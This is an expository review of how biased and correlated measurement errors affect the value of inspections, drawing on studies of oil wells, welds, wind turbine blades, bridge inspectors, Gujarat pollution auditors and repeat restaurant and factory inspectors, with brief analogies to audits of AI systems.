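### A rule that ignores bias

The operator of the simulated well acts on uncorrected readings, although the errors would be easy to spot. After two years the scale is about 4 mm thick, so a gauge with a 10 mm bias shows about 14 mm or −6 mm. A negative thickness is impossible. One inspection would therefore reveal the direction of a persistent bias, and the operator could correct for it from then on. Even with a 2 mm bias, the first reading would be about 6 mm or 2 mm, and readings in either case would typically vary by less than 1 mm.

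The same reasoning applies to fresh bias. The operator knows roughly how fast scale grows and when someone last cleaned the pipe, so a reading that is 10 mm off stands out each time. If the operator corrected for these errors, both kinds of bias would do little damage in the well, and the difference between them would nearly disappear.

Giordano, Quqa and Limongelli (2023), in *The value of monitoring a structural health monitoring system*, cite Ali and colleagues as one of the few groups to have studied how data quality affects the value of information. In Giordano and colleagues' own method, the decision maker knows that sensors can drift, become unusually noisy or stop sending data, and interprets each reading using its probability given the condition of both the sensors and the structure. The method also calculates the value of a tool that checks the sensors, allowing for the tool's own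 mistakes, so the owner can compare that value with the tool's price.

A fixed rule is still realistic in many settings. For example, a contract that lets a company deploy an AI system if its audit score is above 90 applies to the raw score, even if everyone involved suspects that the auditor is lenient. The well example fits that situation better than one in which an operator can learn an instrument's bias from the data, as in later research on wind turbine blades.

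### The welded joint

The second example is a steel weld with a service life of 20 years. It starts with a crack that is 1 mm long on average and grows under repeated loading. The weld fails if the crack reaches 40 mm. The owner sets a limit on the annual probability of failure and schedules an inspection whenever the calculated probability is about to exceed it. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the first inspection is in year 6. If the inspector finds no crack, the calculated probability drops, and the next inspection is due when it climbs back to the limit. If the inspector finds a crack, the owner repairs the weld, which is then as good as new.

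Bias enters this example through the probability of detection. An inspector finds a crack of size *a* with probability

probability of detection = 1 − e^(−*a*/*m*)

where *m* is 2.5 mm for an unbiased inspection. A larger *m* means a less sensitive inspection. Ali and colleagues add 150%, 200% or 250% of 2.5 mm to *m*, which makes it 6.25, 7.5 or 8.75 mm. The chance of finding a 5 mm crack then falls from 86% to 55%, 49% or 44%. Under persistent bias, one of these values applies for the whole 20 years. Under fresh bias, each inspection has one of the three at random.

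Failure costs 1 unit, a repair 0.01 and an inspection 0.001. Lowering the limit on the probability of failure leads to more inspections and repairs but fewer failures. Ali and colleagues calculated the total cost for six limits between 0.00005 and 0.01. The cheapest limit was 0.001 without bias and 0.005 with either kind of bias. These two limits are next to each other in the list of six, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain, but an increase makes sense. When an inspection is less likely to find a crack, it prevents fewer failures, so the owner saves money by ordering fewer inspections and accepting more risk.

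At every limit, costs were lowest when the inspections had no bias. The difference shrank as the limit rose and left fewer inspections that could be wrong. Costs were nearly the same whether the bias was persistent or fresh.

The inspection dates also changed with the bias, which implies that the weld's owner knows how insensitive the inspections are and plans for it. The operator of the well does not allow for this. The weld results therefore show the effect of inspections that the owner knows are poor. An owner who wrongly believed the inspections were unbiased would put the chance of missing a 5 mm crack at 14%, when it was about 51% on average, and would wait too long before the next inspection.

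### Why the type of bias hardly matters for the weld

Ali and colleagues attribute the small difference between persistent and fresh bias to the small number of inspections in 20 years. Nielsen (2022), in *Value of information of structural health monitoring with temporally dependent observations*, considers it reasonable to treat inspections as independent when they are several years apart, but warns against extending this to frequent inspections or continuous monitoring. Nielsen also cites Straub and Faber, who concluded in an earlier study that dependence between inspections usually matters less than other sources of uncertainty. They studied inspections of different places on a structure, however, so their finding is only indirect evidence about repeated inspections of one weld.

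A long interval between inspections does not by itself make their errors independent. Nielsen points out that a crack in an awkward location is harder to find at every inspection, however many years apart they are. Errors that come from the inspector or the weather can change from one visit to the next.

The weld results have another possible explanation. In the well, a bias drawn anew for each inspection can be too high at one and too low at the next. In the weld, all three possible biases make the inspection less sensitive, so a bad inspection can never be followed by an unusually sensitive one. The three biases are also similar in size, so drawing a new one each time changes little.

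A small calculation can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose that a crack stays at 5 mm and inspectors look for it several times. The table gives the chance that they miss it every time, first with the three biases from the study and then with biases in both directions. In the second case, *m* is equally likely to be its normal value multiplied by 3.5 (8.75 mm) or divided by 3.5 (0.71 mm).

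| Inspections | No bias | Study's biases, persistent | Study's biases, fresh | Both directions, persistent | Both directions, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 50.9% | 50.9% | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 26.1% | 25.9% | 15.9% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 13.5% | 13.2% | 9.0% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.005% | 3.7% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 0.2% |

With the study's biases, persistent and fresh bias give almost the same result even after five inspections. When biases run in both directions, the chance of missing the crack is twice as high under persistent bias as under fresh bias after two inspections, and four times as high after three. The study's choice of biases would therefore have hidden most of the effect of dependence even if the owner had inspected the weld more often.

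Real cracks grow between inspections and become easier to find, so these percentages do not apply directly to the simulated weld. The comparison still indicates that the weld example was a poor test of whether dependence matters. The example does clearly show that losing sensitivity is expensive, whether or not the loss recurs in the same form.

### Whether dependence lowers the value of inspections

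Ali and colleagues conclude that biases generally reduce the value of information and that dependence between biases reduces it further. The first claim is fairly well supported. Biased inspections led to higher costs at every limit in the weld, and the exceptions in the well arise because cleaning is so cheap. The evidence for the second claim comes almost entirely from the well, since the weld showed no clear difference. In the well, the effect depends on a rule that ignores bias, and the rough check found one combination in which persistent bias was better than fresh bias.

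The rule also helps explain why fresh bias usually does better in the well. A single high reading is enough to trigger a cleaning, so every new draw gives the operator another chance to act. Similarly, if an operator deploys an AI system only when it passes every audit, one fail is enough to stop deployment. In both cases the serious mistake is failing to act several times in a row, and persistent bias makes that more likely. Persistent bias would be better if the operator wanted to know how fast the scale was growing, because it cancels when one reading is subtracted from the next.

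Averages also leave out a difference in risk. In the rough check with inspections every two years, an operator whose gauge has a persistent bias gains either 171 million or 97 million, depending on the direction of the error. Under fresh bias, high and low readings tend to balance out over the 30 years, so results vary much less from one well to another. A company with a hundred wells could average out persistent biases too, if each well had its own gauge with an unrelated error. If it used one biased gauge for all hundred, it would clean them all too early or all too late. Ali and colleagues did not model errors shared between locations, but they say the same method could be used to study them.

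## Monitoring of wind turbine blades

The owner of the simulated weld had it inspected only a few times in 20 years, but a sensor on a wind turbine can take a reading every day, so a persistent error can recur thousands of times. Nielsen simulated such a sensor to find out what an operator loses by treating its readings as independent. Nielsen also considered an operator who knows that the errors persist and learns about them from the data, whereas the operator of the oil well acted on raw readings.

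### A sensor with blind spots

Nielsen based the example on turbine blades and assumed the costs and error rates. Damage to a blade passes through seven stages, the last being failure. Without maintenance, a blade fails after 20 years on average, which is also its planned service life.

The sensor produces an index that tends to rise with damage:

average reading = damage × sensitivity

Damage runs from 0 for a sound blade to 1 at failure. The sensor's sensitivity depends on where the defect is, and is equally likely to be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The sensor registers all of the damage at a sensitivity of 1 and none of it at 0. Sensitivity stays the same until someone repairs the blade. This is a persistent bias like that of Ali and colleagues' badly mounted strain gauge, except that it multiplies the reading. Such a bias is physically plausible, since a fixed sensor's chance of detecting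 a crack can depend on the distance between them, as *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* notes.

Each reading also has a random error of typically 0.2. The operator averages 30 readings a month, which reduces the random error to about 0.04 but leaves the sensitivity unchanged. When the damage is 0.75, differences in sensitivity typically move the reading by 0.26. The error correlation ρ between monthly averages is therefore about 0.98, and a year of them is equivalent to 1.02 independent monthly averages.

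The operator can also send inspectors, who find 40% of defects at the second stage of damage and 95% at the fifth, and correctly measure any defect they find. Nielsen assumes that the inspectors' errors are independent from one inspection to the next and unrelated to the sensor's.

### Updating beliefs about damage and sensitivity

The operator who models the readings correctly uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that new evidence changes together. It assigns a probability to every combination of damage stage, growth rate and sensitivity, 126 in all. Each month brings two steps:

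1. The network moves some probability towards worse damage, to allow for a month's growth, and leaves the sensitivity as it was.
2. It multiplies the probability of each combination by the chance of getting that month's reading if the combination were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

A reading of 0.3, for example, could come from damage of 0.3 with a sensitivity of 1, damage of 0.5 with a sensitivity of 0.6, or damage of 0.75 with a sensitivity of 0.4, so all three become more likely. If inspectors then measure the damage at 0.75, the sensitivity is probably 0.4, and the operator can correct later readings of the same defect. Without an inspection, the operator has only the trend, and a slow rise could mean that the damage is growing slowly or that the sensor barely registers it.

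The most important issue is how to interpret the absence of a signal. Suppose a blade has a 10% chance of having a serious defect, and the sensor never detects one in six such defects but always detects the others. The table gives the chance of a defect after several months without a signal.

| Silent months | Readings treated as independent | Sensitivity treated as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
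| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 1.8% |
| 6 | 0.0002% | 1.8% |

The first month without an alarm is good evidence that a blade is sound, whether or not the sensor's sensitivity is fixed. If it is fixed, further months without an alarm add no evidence, because the sensor will keep missing any defect it could not detect in the first month. Any hidden defect keeps growing, so the correctly calculated probability of failure rises again during a long period without alarms, until it is high enough to justify an inspection.

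### What the mistake costs

In Nielsen's analysis, a repair before failure costs 37.5 times as much as an inspection, and a failure costs 500 times as much. The operator can inspect at fixed intervals, whenever the monthly reading passes an alarm threshold, or whenever the calculated probability of failure passes a limit. The method extends *Computational framework for risk-based planning of inspections, maintenance and condition monitoring* (Nielsen and Sørensen, 2018), which distinguishes simple decision rules, based on constants or direct observations, from more advanced ones.

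In the table, the value of information is the saving compared with yearly inspections and no sensor.

| Plan | Cost over 20 years | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly inspections, no sensor | 64 | 0 |
| Independent readings | 46 | +18 |
| Dependent readings, modelled correctly | 47 | +17 |
| Dependent readings, assumed independent | 184 | −120 |
| Dependent readings, best simple alarm threshold | 154 | −90 |
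| Repair only after failure | 285 | not applicable |

When readings are independent, the sensor's sensitivity varies at random from month to month instead of staying fixed. An operator who wrongly assumes independence expects the sensor to save 18 but loses 120. Compared with using the correct model, this mistake adds 137 to the cost of each blade, about the cost of one extra failure for every four blades.

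At the published growth rates, an uninspected blade fails about 0.57 times in 20 years, which at 500 per failure gives the figure of 285. The 46 and 47 each come from 10,000 simulated lifetimes, so some of the difference between them could be due to chance. Nielsen leaves out the cost of the sensor, so an operator should pay at most 17 to buy, install and run it for 20 years.

The negative values arise because each plan with a sensor replaces yearly inspections with inspections prompted by the sensor's readings. Konakli and Faber's definition implies that a free sensor could not cause a loss for an operator who kept the yearly inspections and could ignore the sensor. The loss of 120 comes from cancelling inspections when the sensor gives no alarm.

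### Why a simple alarm fails

With independent readings, a simple alarm with the best threshold, an index of about 0.6, works almost as well as the calculated probability of failure. If the sensitivity is fixed, this threshold is far too high. Damage never exceeds 1, so a defect with a sensitivity of 0, 0.2 or 0.4 cannot produce an average reading of 0.6. Half of all defects would therefore grow to failure without an alarm. Half of 285 is about 142, which accounts for most of the 182 that Nielsen calculates for this rule.

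An operator who knows about the dependence can lower the threshold to about 0.2, the best value, which reduces the cost to 154. This leads to earlier repairs, but the sensor still cannot detect one defect in six. Those defects alone cost about 48, a sixth of 285. Even if the operator handled the other five sixths at the same cost as with independent readings, the total would be about 86. Alarms alone would therefore still cost more than yearly inspections, whatever the threshold.

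Making the sensor noisier reduced the cost of the simple alarm when readings were dependent. Nielsen attributes this to extra inspections at almost random times, which find some of the defects that the sensor cannot. Nielsen suggests a more deliberate version, in which the operator responds to alarms but also inspects after a set period without one. For an AI system, the equivalent would be an audit by a different method after a long run of clean results from the usual tests.

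### What the correct model needs

The correct model recovers nearly all of the sensor's value because it limits how much the absence of an alarm can lower the estimated chance of a defect, and it can trigger an inspection when doubt remains. An inspector has a 95% chance of finding a fifth-stage defect even if the sensor cannot detect it at all. The model would recover less if the same defects were hard for both the sensor and the inspector to find, for example because they were deep inside the blade. Nielsen's example does not include that possibility.

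The operator also needs to know how sensitivity varies from defect to defect. Nielsen assumes that test campaigns have established this. Such campaigns are possible. *Quantifying the value of SHM for wind turbine blades*, by Nielsen, Tcherniak and Ulriksen, evaluated a real monitoring system using tests on a 225-kilowatt Vestas turbine. However, *Risk-Based Decision Modelling for Wind Turbine Leading Edge Erosion* (2025) cautions that measurement campaigns may not be representative.

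A small gap in the tests could undo the correct model's advantage. Suppose a test campaign included no blind spots, so the operator believed sensitivity was always at least 0.2. The operator would then expect damage of 0.75 to produce an average reading of at least 0.15, about four times the random error in a monthly average. After one month without a signal, the operator would almost rule out such damage, although one defect in six would still be invisible. The operator would be nearly as overconfident as one who assumed independence.

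### When ignoring dependence does little harm

Nielsen repeated the calculations with a higher minimum sensitivity. At a minimum of 0.8, the operator who ignored dependence did only slightly worse than the one who modelled it correctly, and every plan with a sensor beat yearly inspections. At 0.6, a simple alarm was still worthwhile if the operator accounted for dependence when choosing the threshold, but both plans that ignored dependence were worse than having no sensor.

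The published inputs also give the size of the shared error and the correlation ρ in each case, for damage of 0.75:

| Minimum sensitivity | Typical shared error | ρ between monthly averages | Value when the operator ignores dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.98 | Strongly negative |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.92 | Negative |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.81 | Positive |

The errors in repeated blade readings are highly correlated (0.81), so a year of readings counts as only about 1.2 independent ones. Ignoring this correlation does little harm because the shared error is too small to hide serious damage. To judge whether repeated audits are misleading, an operator therefore needs to know both how correlated the auditor's errors are and whether the shared error is large enough to change a decision.

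Changing the cost of inspections, repairs or failures generally did not change the ranking of the plans. The exception was a failure cost of only 50, at which all the plans cost about the same. A failure then costs only a third more than a repair, so there is little reason to look for damage.

Nielsen also found that every plan with a sensor did better than scheduled inspections when blades lasted much longer on average. This result is weak support for ignoring dependence. If the average time to failure is 100 years, repairing a blade only after it fails costs about 1 over its 20-year life. Even inspections every five years, the longest interval in the main example, cost 3 or more. A plan with a sensor that never gave an alarm would therefore do better than scheduled inspections, because it would avoid the cost of inspecting.

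### Learning inspectors' biases from bridge records

Other structural engineers have been slow to take up the problem. In *A Value of Information-based assessment of strain-based thickness loss monitoring*, Silionis and Anyfantis (2025) calculate the value of sensors that detect corrosion in ship hulls, and assume that errors at different times are independent. In *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*, Li, Beck and colleagues (2026) write that standard planning methods generally treat the relationship between a structure's condition and its readings as known and fixed, so new data do not correct it. Human inspectors can also cause dependence, because their earlier results may influence what they report next, as Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analysis of Reliability and Effectiveness of Repeated Inspections*.

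Laurent, Deka and colleagues in Montreal (2023) have gone further in *Analytical Inference for the Inspectors Uncertainty Using Network-Scale Visual Inspections*, estimating inspectors' persistent biases from real bridge inspections in Quebec. Inspectors rate each part of a bridge, and the ratings convert to a scale from 25 (worst) to 100 (perfect). Most parts have had only a few inspections, but each inspector has rated many parts, and the researchers use this overlap to estimate how lenient or strict each inspector is.

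Suppose one inspector rates a beam at 80, and another rates it at 84 three years later, although nobody has repaired it. A beam's condition does not improve without repair, so at least one of the ratings is wrong. It is impossible to tell which from a single beam, but if the second inspector's ratings are higher than expected on hundreds of beams, that inspector is probably lenient. The method jointly estimates the beams' condition and the inspectors' biases, much as Nielsen's network does with damage and sensitivity.

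Laurent and colleagues first tested this on 250 simulated inspectors with known biases of up to 4 points in either direction. The more accurate of their two methods recovered the biases with a typical error of 0.7 points. When they left bias out of the model, their estimates of the inspectors' random errors became too large, because the model counted consistent leniency or strictness as random error. An operator who made this mistake would wrongly expect the errors in one inspector's repeated ratings to average out.

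They then applied the model to inspections of about 52,000 beams on 5,998 Quebec bridges. Allowing for bias improved predictions of inspections held back from the model. The true condition of these beams is unknown, so the improvement shows that the model predicts ratings better, which is weaker evidence than recovering known biases.

Laurent and colleagues assume that inspectors are unbiased on average, so their method can estimate only relative bias and cannot detect leniency that all inspectors share. They also assume that inspectors' errors are independent of each other and that each inspector's performance does not change over time. Nielsen's operator can learn about a sensor's error because inspectors measure the damage separately, but the Quebec data contain only inspectors' ratings.

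### Partial pooling

An inspector may have rated hundreds of beams but only a few road surfaces. In *Scalable probabilistic deterioration model based on visual inspections and structural attributes*, Fakhri, Hamida and Goulet (2025) compared two ways of estimating inspectors' biases, using records from 325 inspectors and five types of bridge part. One estimated a separate bias for each type, and the other estimated a single bias for each inspector from all types together. In the final test, the single bias gave better predictions for four types but slightly worse ones for beams.

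Partial pooling is a compromise between these two approaches. It gives each type its own estimate but pulls that estimate towards the inspector's overall average, and the pull is strongest where data are scarce. In a simple version with a known overall average, the weight on the type's own data is

weight = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*)

where τ is the typical difference between types, σ is the typical random error and *n* is the number of inspections of that type.

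Suppose an inspector's ratings are 2 points too high on average across all types, but 6 points too high in four inspections of road surfaces. If τ is 1 and σ is 4, the road-surface data get a weight of 0.2, and the estimated bias for road surfaces is 2.8 points. If the 6-point average came from 100 inspections instead of four, the weight would be 0.86 and the estimate 5.4. In practice, engineers also estimate τ from the data, so the amount of pooling depends on how much the groups seem to differ.

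Engineers can apply the same method to locations on a structure. If two sections of pipe corrode at similar rates, measurements from one improve the estimate for the other, even if nobody has inspected the second section recently. This can make an inspection more valuable, because it informs decisions about several places. An audit of one AI system would also be more valuable if its results applied to similar systems.

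Shared errors are a risk here too. If one tool measures every section of pipe and reads 1 mm too high, pooling carries the error into all the estimates. A partial pooling model can include a term for the tool's bias, but the engineer needs a way to estimate that bias, such as a second tool with unrelated errors or a section whose true thickness is known.

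## Audits of factories and restaurants by human inspectors

A human auditor, unlike a gauge, may benefit from reporting a low reading, because in most audit markets the organisation under audit chooses the auditor and pays the fee. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports what happened when the Indian state of Gujarat changed that arrangement for some of its industrial plants.

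Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires an audit firm, which visits in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and boiler chimney, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules are strict on paper. Auditors need a new certificate every two years, the regulator can decertify anyone who files a false report, and a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

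Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing all the required samples at a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were therefore presumably reporting figures for samples they had never taken.

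### The Gujarat experiment

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and lasted two years. The researchers chose 233 plants at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
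3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate they were.

The repeated readings are back-checks, independent measurements that test the auditor rather than the factory. Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods. Auditors knew that one in five readings would get a back-check, but not which ones.

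A back-check can reveal an auditor's bias because the plant's true pollution largely drops out of the comparison:

audit reading − back-check reading = auditor's error − back-checker's error + change in pollution between visits

Random errors and ordinary fluctuations in pollution average out over many plants, leaving the auditors' bias relative to the back-checkers'. If both groups rely on the same flawed laboratory method, the bias from that method also cancels out, so the back-checks cannot detect it.

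To set the accuracy pay, the researchers divided each difference by the pollutant's typical spread and averaged the results across pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Readings too high for one pollutant could offset readings too low for another, so the scheme rewarded auditors more for being unbiased than for being precise.

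Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants had no warning, and the results affected neither their pay nor the regulator's view of them. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups.

### What the back-checks found

Under the old system, auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations lower than the back-checks. About 85% of audit readings were within the legal limits, compared with 56% of back-check readings, so about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The bias was also stable, since the average reported level hardly changed over the six audit seasons.

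For airborne particles, where the limit is 150 milligrams per cubic metre, auditors reported 93% of plants as compliant. In the back-checks, 59% were over the limit. Most of the audit readings fell in a narrow band just below it:

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Audits | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Plants that did just enough to comply could also produce readings close to the limit, but then the back-checks would cluster there too. Plants may also have run more cleanly on the day of the audit, since they knew the date in advance. That could explain part of the average gap, but it does not explain the bunching well, because emissions vary too much for a plant to hit such a narrow target reliably.

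Only 7% of audits found a plant over the particle limit, although 59% of plants were over it. Even if all of those findings were correct, (59 − 7) / 93, or 56%, of the plants with a clean report were over the limit. A clean report therefore lowered the chance of a violation from 59% to 56% at best, which would rarely change a regulator's decision. In practice, the regulator reviewed the reports mostly as a formality.

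Under the reform, the rate of false compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Readings rose by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the back-checks, removing about 70% of the bias. The bunching in the table shows that some false reporting continued.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants in the reformed system. The firms' leniency therefore depended on who chose and paid them, and the same firm could have two different biases at once. The method that Laurent and colleagues used for bridge inspectors would not have detected this, because it gives each inspector a single constant bias.

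Two firms that share no data or methods may still make the same errors if the same plant hires both. The experiment did not measure the correlation ρ between the errors of successive auditors of a plant, but pressure on every auditor in the market would tend to raise this correlation.

### Which parts of the reform mattered

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four parts, because Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each one alone and introduced them together. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who gets higher pay but no back-checks can take the extra money without doing the work. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency still win clients, even when someone checks their work. If nobody regulates the fee, even a randomly assigned auditor may not earn enough to cover the cost of taking samples.

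Evidence on the separate effects of two parts of the reform is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Accuracy pay began at all these plants at the same time, so this estimate assumes that nothing else changed then. Audit firms also reported more accurately at old-system plants after one of their clients had received a back-check, which suggests that the risk of a back-check improves accuracy on its own. A regulator who copied only one part of the reform could not count on an 80% reduction.

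### A bias that depends on the legal limit

The Gujarat auditors differed from a miscalibrated gauge in an important way. A simple gauge is off by a fixed amount, but their error depended on where the plant stood in relation to the limit. Suppose the limit is 150, one gauge always reads 30 too low, and one auditor always writes down 145:

| True level | Gauge reading | Auditor's report |
|---|---|---|
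| 60 | 30 | 145 |
| 140 | 110 | 145 |
| 200 | 170 | 145 |
| 300 | 270 | 145 |

Anyone who learns that a gauge reads 30 too low can add 30 to every reading and recover the truth. This kind of correction doesn't work for an auditor who would file the same report for a clean plant and a very dirty one. Auditors in Gujarat were not this extreme, but the back-checks also found more very low particle readings than the audits did. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors reported narrow compliance by default because it was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low level.

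This kind of bias also hides changes. If the true level rises from 200 to 300, the gauge shows the full increase, but the auditor reports no change.

If the regulator changed the limit, the auditor's error would probably change too. With the limit lowered to 100, an auditor who wanted to keep the client would have to report something like 95. An estimate of the auditor's bias under one limit may therefore be useless under another. The same could happen with AI audits if a contract sets a pass mark and the developer picks the auditor. A cluster of scores just above the pass mark would be a warning sign, but only independent measurements could show whether auditors were being lenient or developers had stopped improving their systems once they expected to pass.

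### Deterrence

Industrial plants responded to the audits by polluting less. At the end of the experiment, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than in the comparison group. The reduction was larger for water pollutants (0.30), and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the overall reduction shrank to 0.11.

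Nearly all of the improvement came from the most polluting plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even if auditors reported honestly.

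The value of information for a single decision leaves out any benefit from the prospect of an audit changing what is inspected. Konakli and Faber's formula assumes that a structure is equally likely to be in a given state whether or not it is inspected. In Gujarat, the prospect of truthful audits changed the corresponding probabilities for factories.

In the earlier example of an AI system, a single audit was worth 0. Now suppose the developer knows the audit is coming and repairs one in five faulty systems beforehand. The chance of a fault drops from 50% to 40%, and a pass lowers it further to 17%. That is below the operator's 20% threshold for deploying, so the operator deploys after a pass. The expected loss falls from 20 to 18.2, and the audit programme is worth 1.8 minus the cost of the repairs.

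Deterrence also makes it misleading to judge auditors by how many problems they report, because a programme that persuades auditees to fix faults in advance will find fewer. Duflo and colleagues valued the Gujarat reform by its effect on pollution. They tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions, including an incomplete estimate of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

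### Auditors who return to the same site

In Gujarat, the main source of shared error was the way plants hired auditors. Errors can also recur because the same auditor returns. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) covers 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. One large company conducted all the audits, checking whether suppliers followed their customers' codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety.

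One study compared audits of the same factory with each other, controlling for the year, the size of the team and the number of earlier audits. Teams reported 4% fewer violations when at least one member had audited the factory before, a drop from 6.5 to 6.2 on average. They reported 8% fewer when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

Short and colleagues propose two reasons for the effect of returning auditors. Auditors may concentrate on the areas where they found problems last time, and they may grow friendly with the managers. The data cannot show which matters more.

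Food inspectors show a similar pattern. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) analysed 12,017 inspections of 3,399 restaurants and other food businesses by 86 inspectors in Alaska and in one county each in Illinois and New Jersey. Inspectors cited 11% fewer violations at businesses they had visited before. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that in Florida, an inspector new to a business reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, after allowing for differences in inspectors' strictness. Jin and Lee attribute the difference to inspectors paying more attention on a first visit.

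None of these three studies had back-checks, so the true number of violations is unknown. Later audits may find fewer violations because managers fixed the earlier ones. In the supply-chain data, the second audit of a factory found about 0.9 fewer violations than the first, and the fourth found 2.8 fewer than the first. Short and colleagues separate this trend from the effect of a returning auditor by comparing factories at the same point in their sequence of audits. The audit company also told them that it assigned staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader, which makes it less likely that returning auditors simply went to better factories. The evidence that detection really fell is fairly strong because the three sets of records come from different settings and show an effect in the same direction.

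An inspector who overlooks the same things at every visit has a persistent bias, and these studies suggest that this bias can grow after the first visit. If it does, repeated audits by the same inspector may show an improvement that did not happen.

### Influence from the previous inspection

An inspector's errors can also carry over from one business to the next. Ibanez and Toffel found that each violation an inspector cited at one business raised the number cited at the next by about 1.5%. When the first business had at least two more violations than at its previous inspection, the inspector cited 8% more violations at the next one. A marked improvement at the first business did not detectably reduce the number cited at the next.

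Inspectors also cited about 3% fewer violations at each successive inspection of the day, so an inspector would cite about 9% fewer at the fourth business than at the first. They cited about 5% fewer when an inspection might run past the usual end of the working day.

Ibanez and Toffel compared each inspector's visits to a business only with the same inspector's other visits there, because neighbouring businesses might have similar problems and an inspector might leave the easy visits until last. They also found no sign that inspectors scheduled businesses with fewer past violations later in the day.

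These effects are small for any one business. The average inspection found 2.4 violations, so a 1.5% increase adds about 0.04. The effects are also closer to a fresh bias than a persistent one, because the same restaurant will probably come at a different point in the inspector's schedule next time. But they link the results of otherwise unrelated businesses that come at similar points in the inspector's day.

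Ibanez and Toffel assume that inspectors never cite violations that do not exist, so more citations mean fewer missed violations. On that assumption, the carry-over from a bad inspection makes the next one more accurate. The later journal version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the carry-over were twice as strong and the effects of the daily schedule disappeared.

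### Rotating auditors

These findings support rotating auditors at regular intervals, because a new auditor has no friendship with the managers and no habit of looking in the same places. Short and colleagues recommend that companies require audit firms to rotate the people they send, and note that California makes businesses change the firm that verifies their greenhouse gas reports every six years. Jin and Lee's simulations of Florida's inspections also indicate that both rotation and training affect the results.

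The benefit depends on how much of the bias belongs to the individual auditor. In the earlier example of averaged scores, each audit had a bias of typically 6 points and a random error of typically 8. Suppose an operator averages six audits:

| Source of the bias | Typical error with the same auditor | Typical error with six different auditors |
|---|---|---|
| All from the individual auditor | 6.8 | 4.1 |
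| Half individual, half common to all auditors (by variance) | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| All common to all auditors | 6.8 | 6.8 |

Gujarat's old system appears to have been close to the last row. It limited each audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, yet auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. Rotation alone did not change the firms' incentive to be lenient, because the plant also chose the replacement. Random assignment does change that incentive.

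Auditors can share blind spots even without financial pressure. *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* (Jin and Lee, 2013) examines a handheld device that reminded Florida's restaurant inspectors of about 1,000 possible violations. Inspectors detected 11% more violations after the state introduced it. They had been overlooking these violations, and replacing one unaided inspector with another might not have helped.

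The 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which killed more than 1,100 garment workers, is a far more serious example. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, TÜV Rheinland and Bureau Veritas had audited different factories in the building, and neither reported its safety defects. We cannot tell from one case how often audit firms miss the same problems, but it shows that hiring a second firm does not guarantee that they will be found.

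Rotation also has drawbacks. Managers at several audit firms told Short and colleagues that sending the same person back makes an audit faster and cheaper, because that person knows the site and the staff. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than one year may be better in complex settings such as financial accounting, where a new auditor has to learn the client's books. The same reasoning would apply to an AI auditor who needs months to understand a developer's systems.

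Training auditors may help as much as rotating them. In the supply-chain audits, teams reported about 0.14 more violations for each extra course their best-trained member had taken. Two more courses would correspond to about the same increase as replacing a returning auditor. This comparison is rough, since neither courses nor returning auditors were assigned at random. The study also counted a team as returning if any member had been to the site before, so it does not show whether replacing half of a team is enough.

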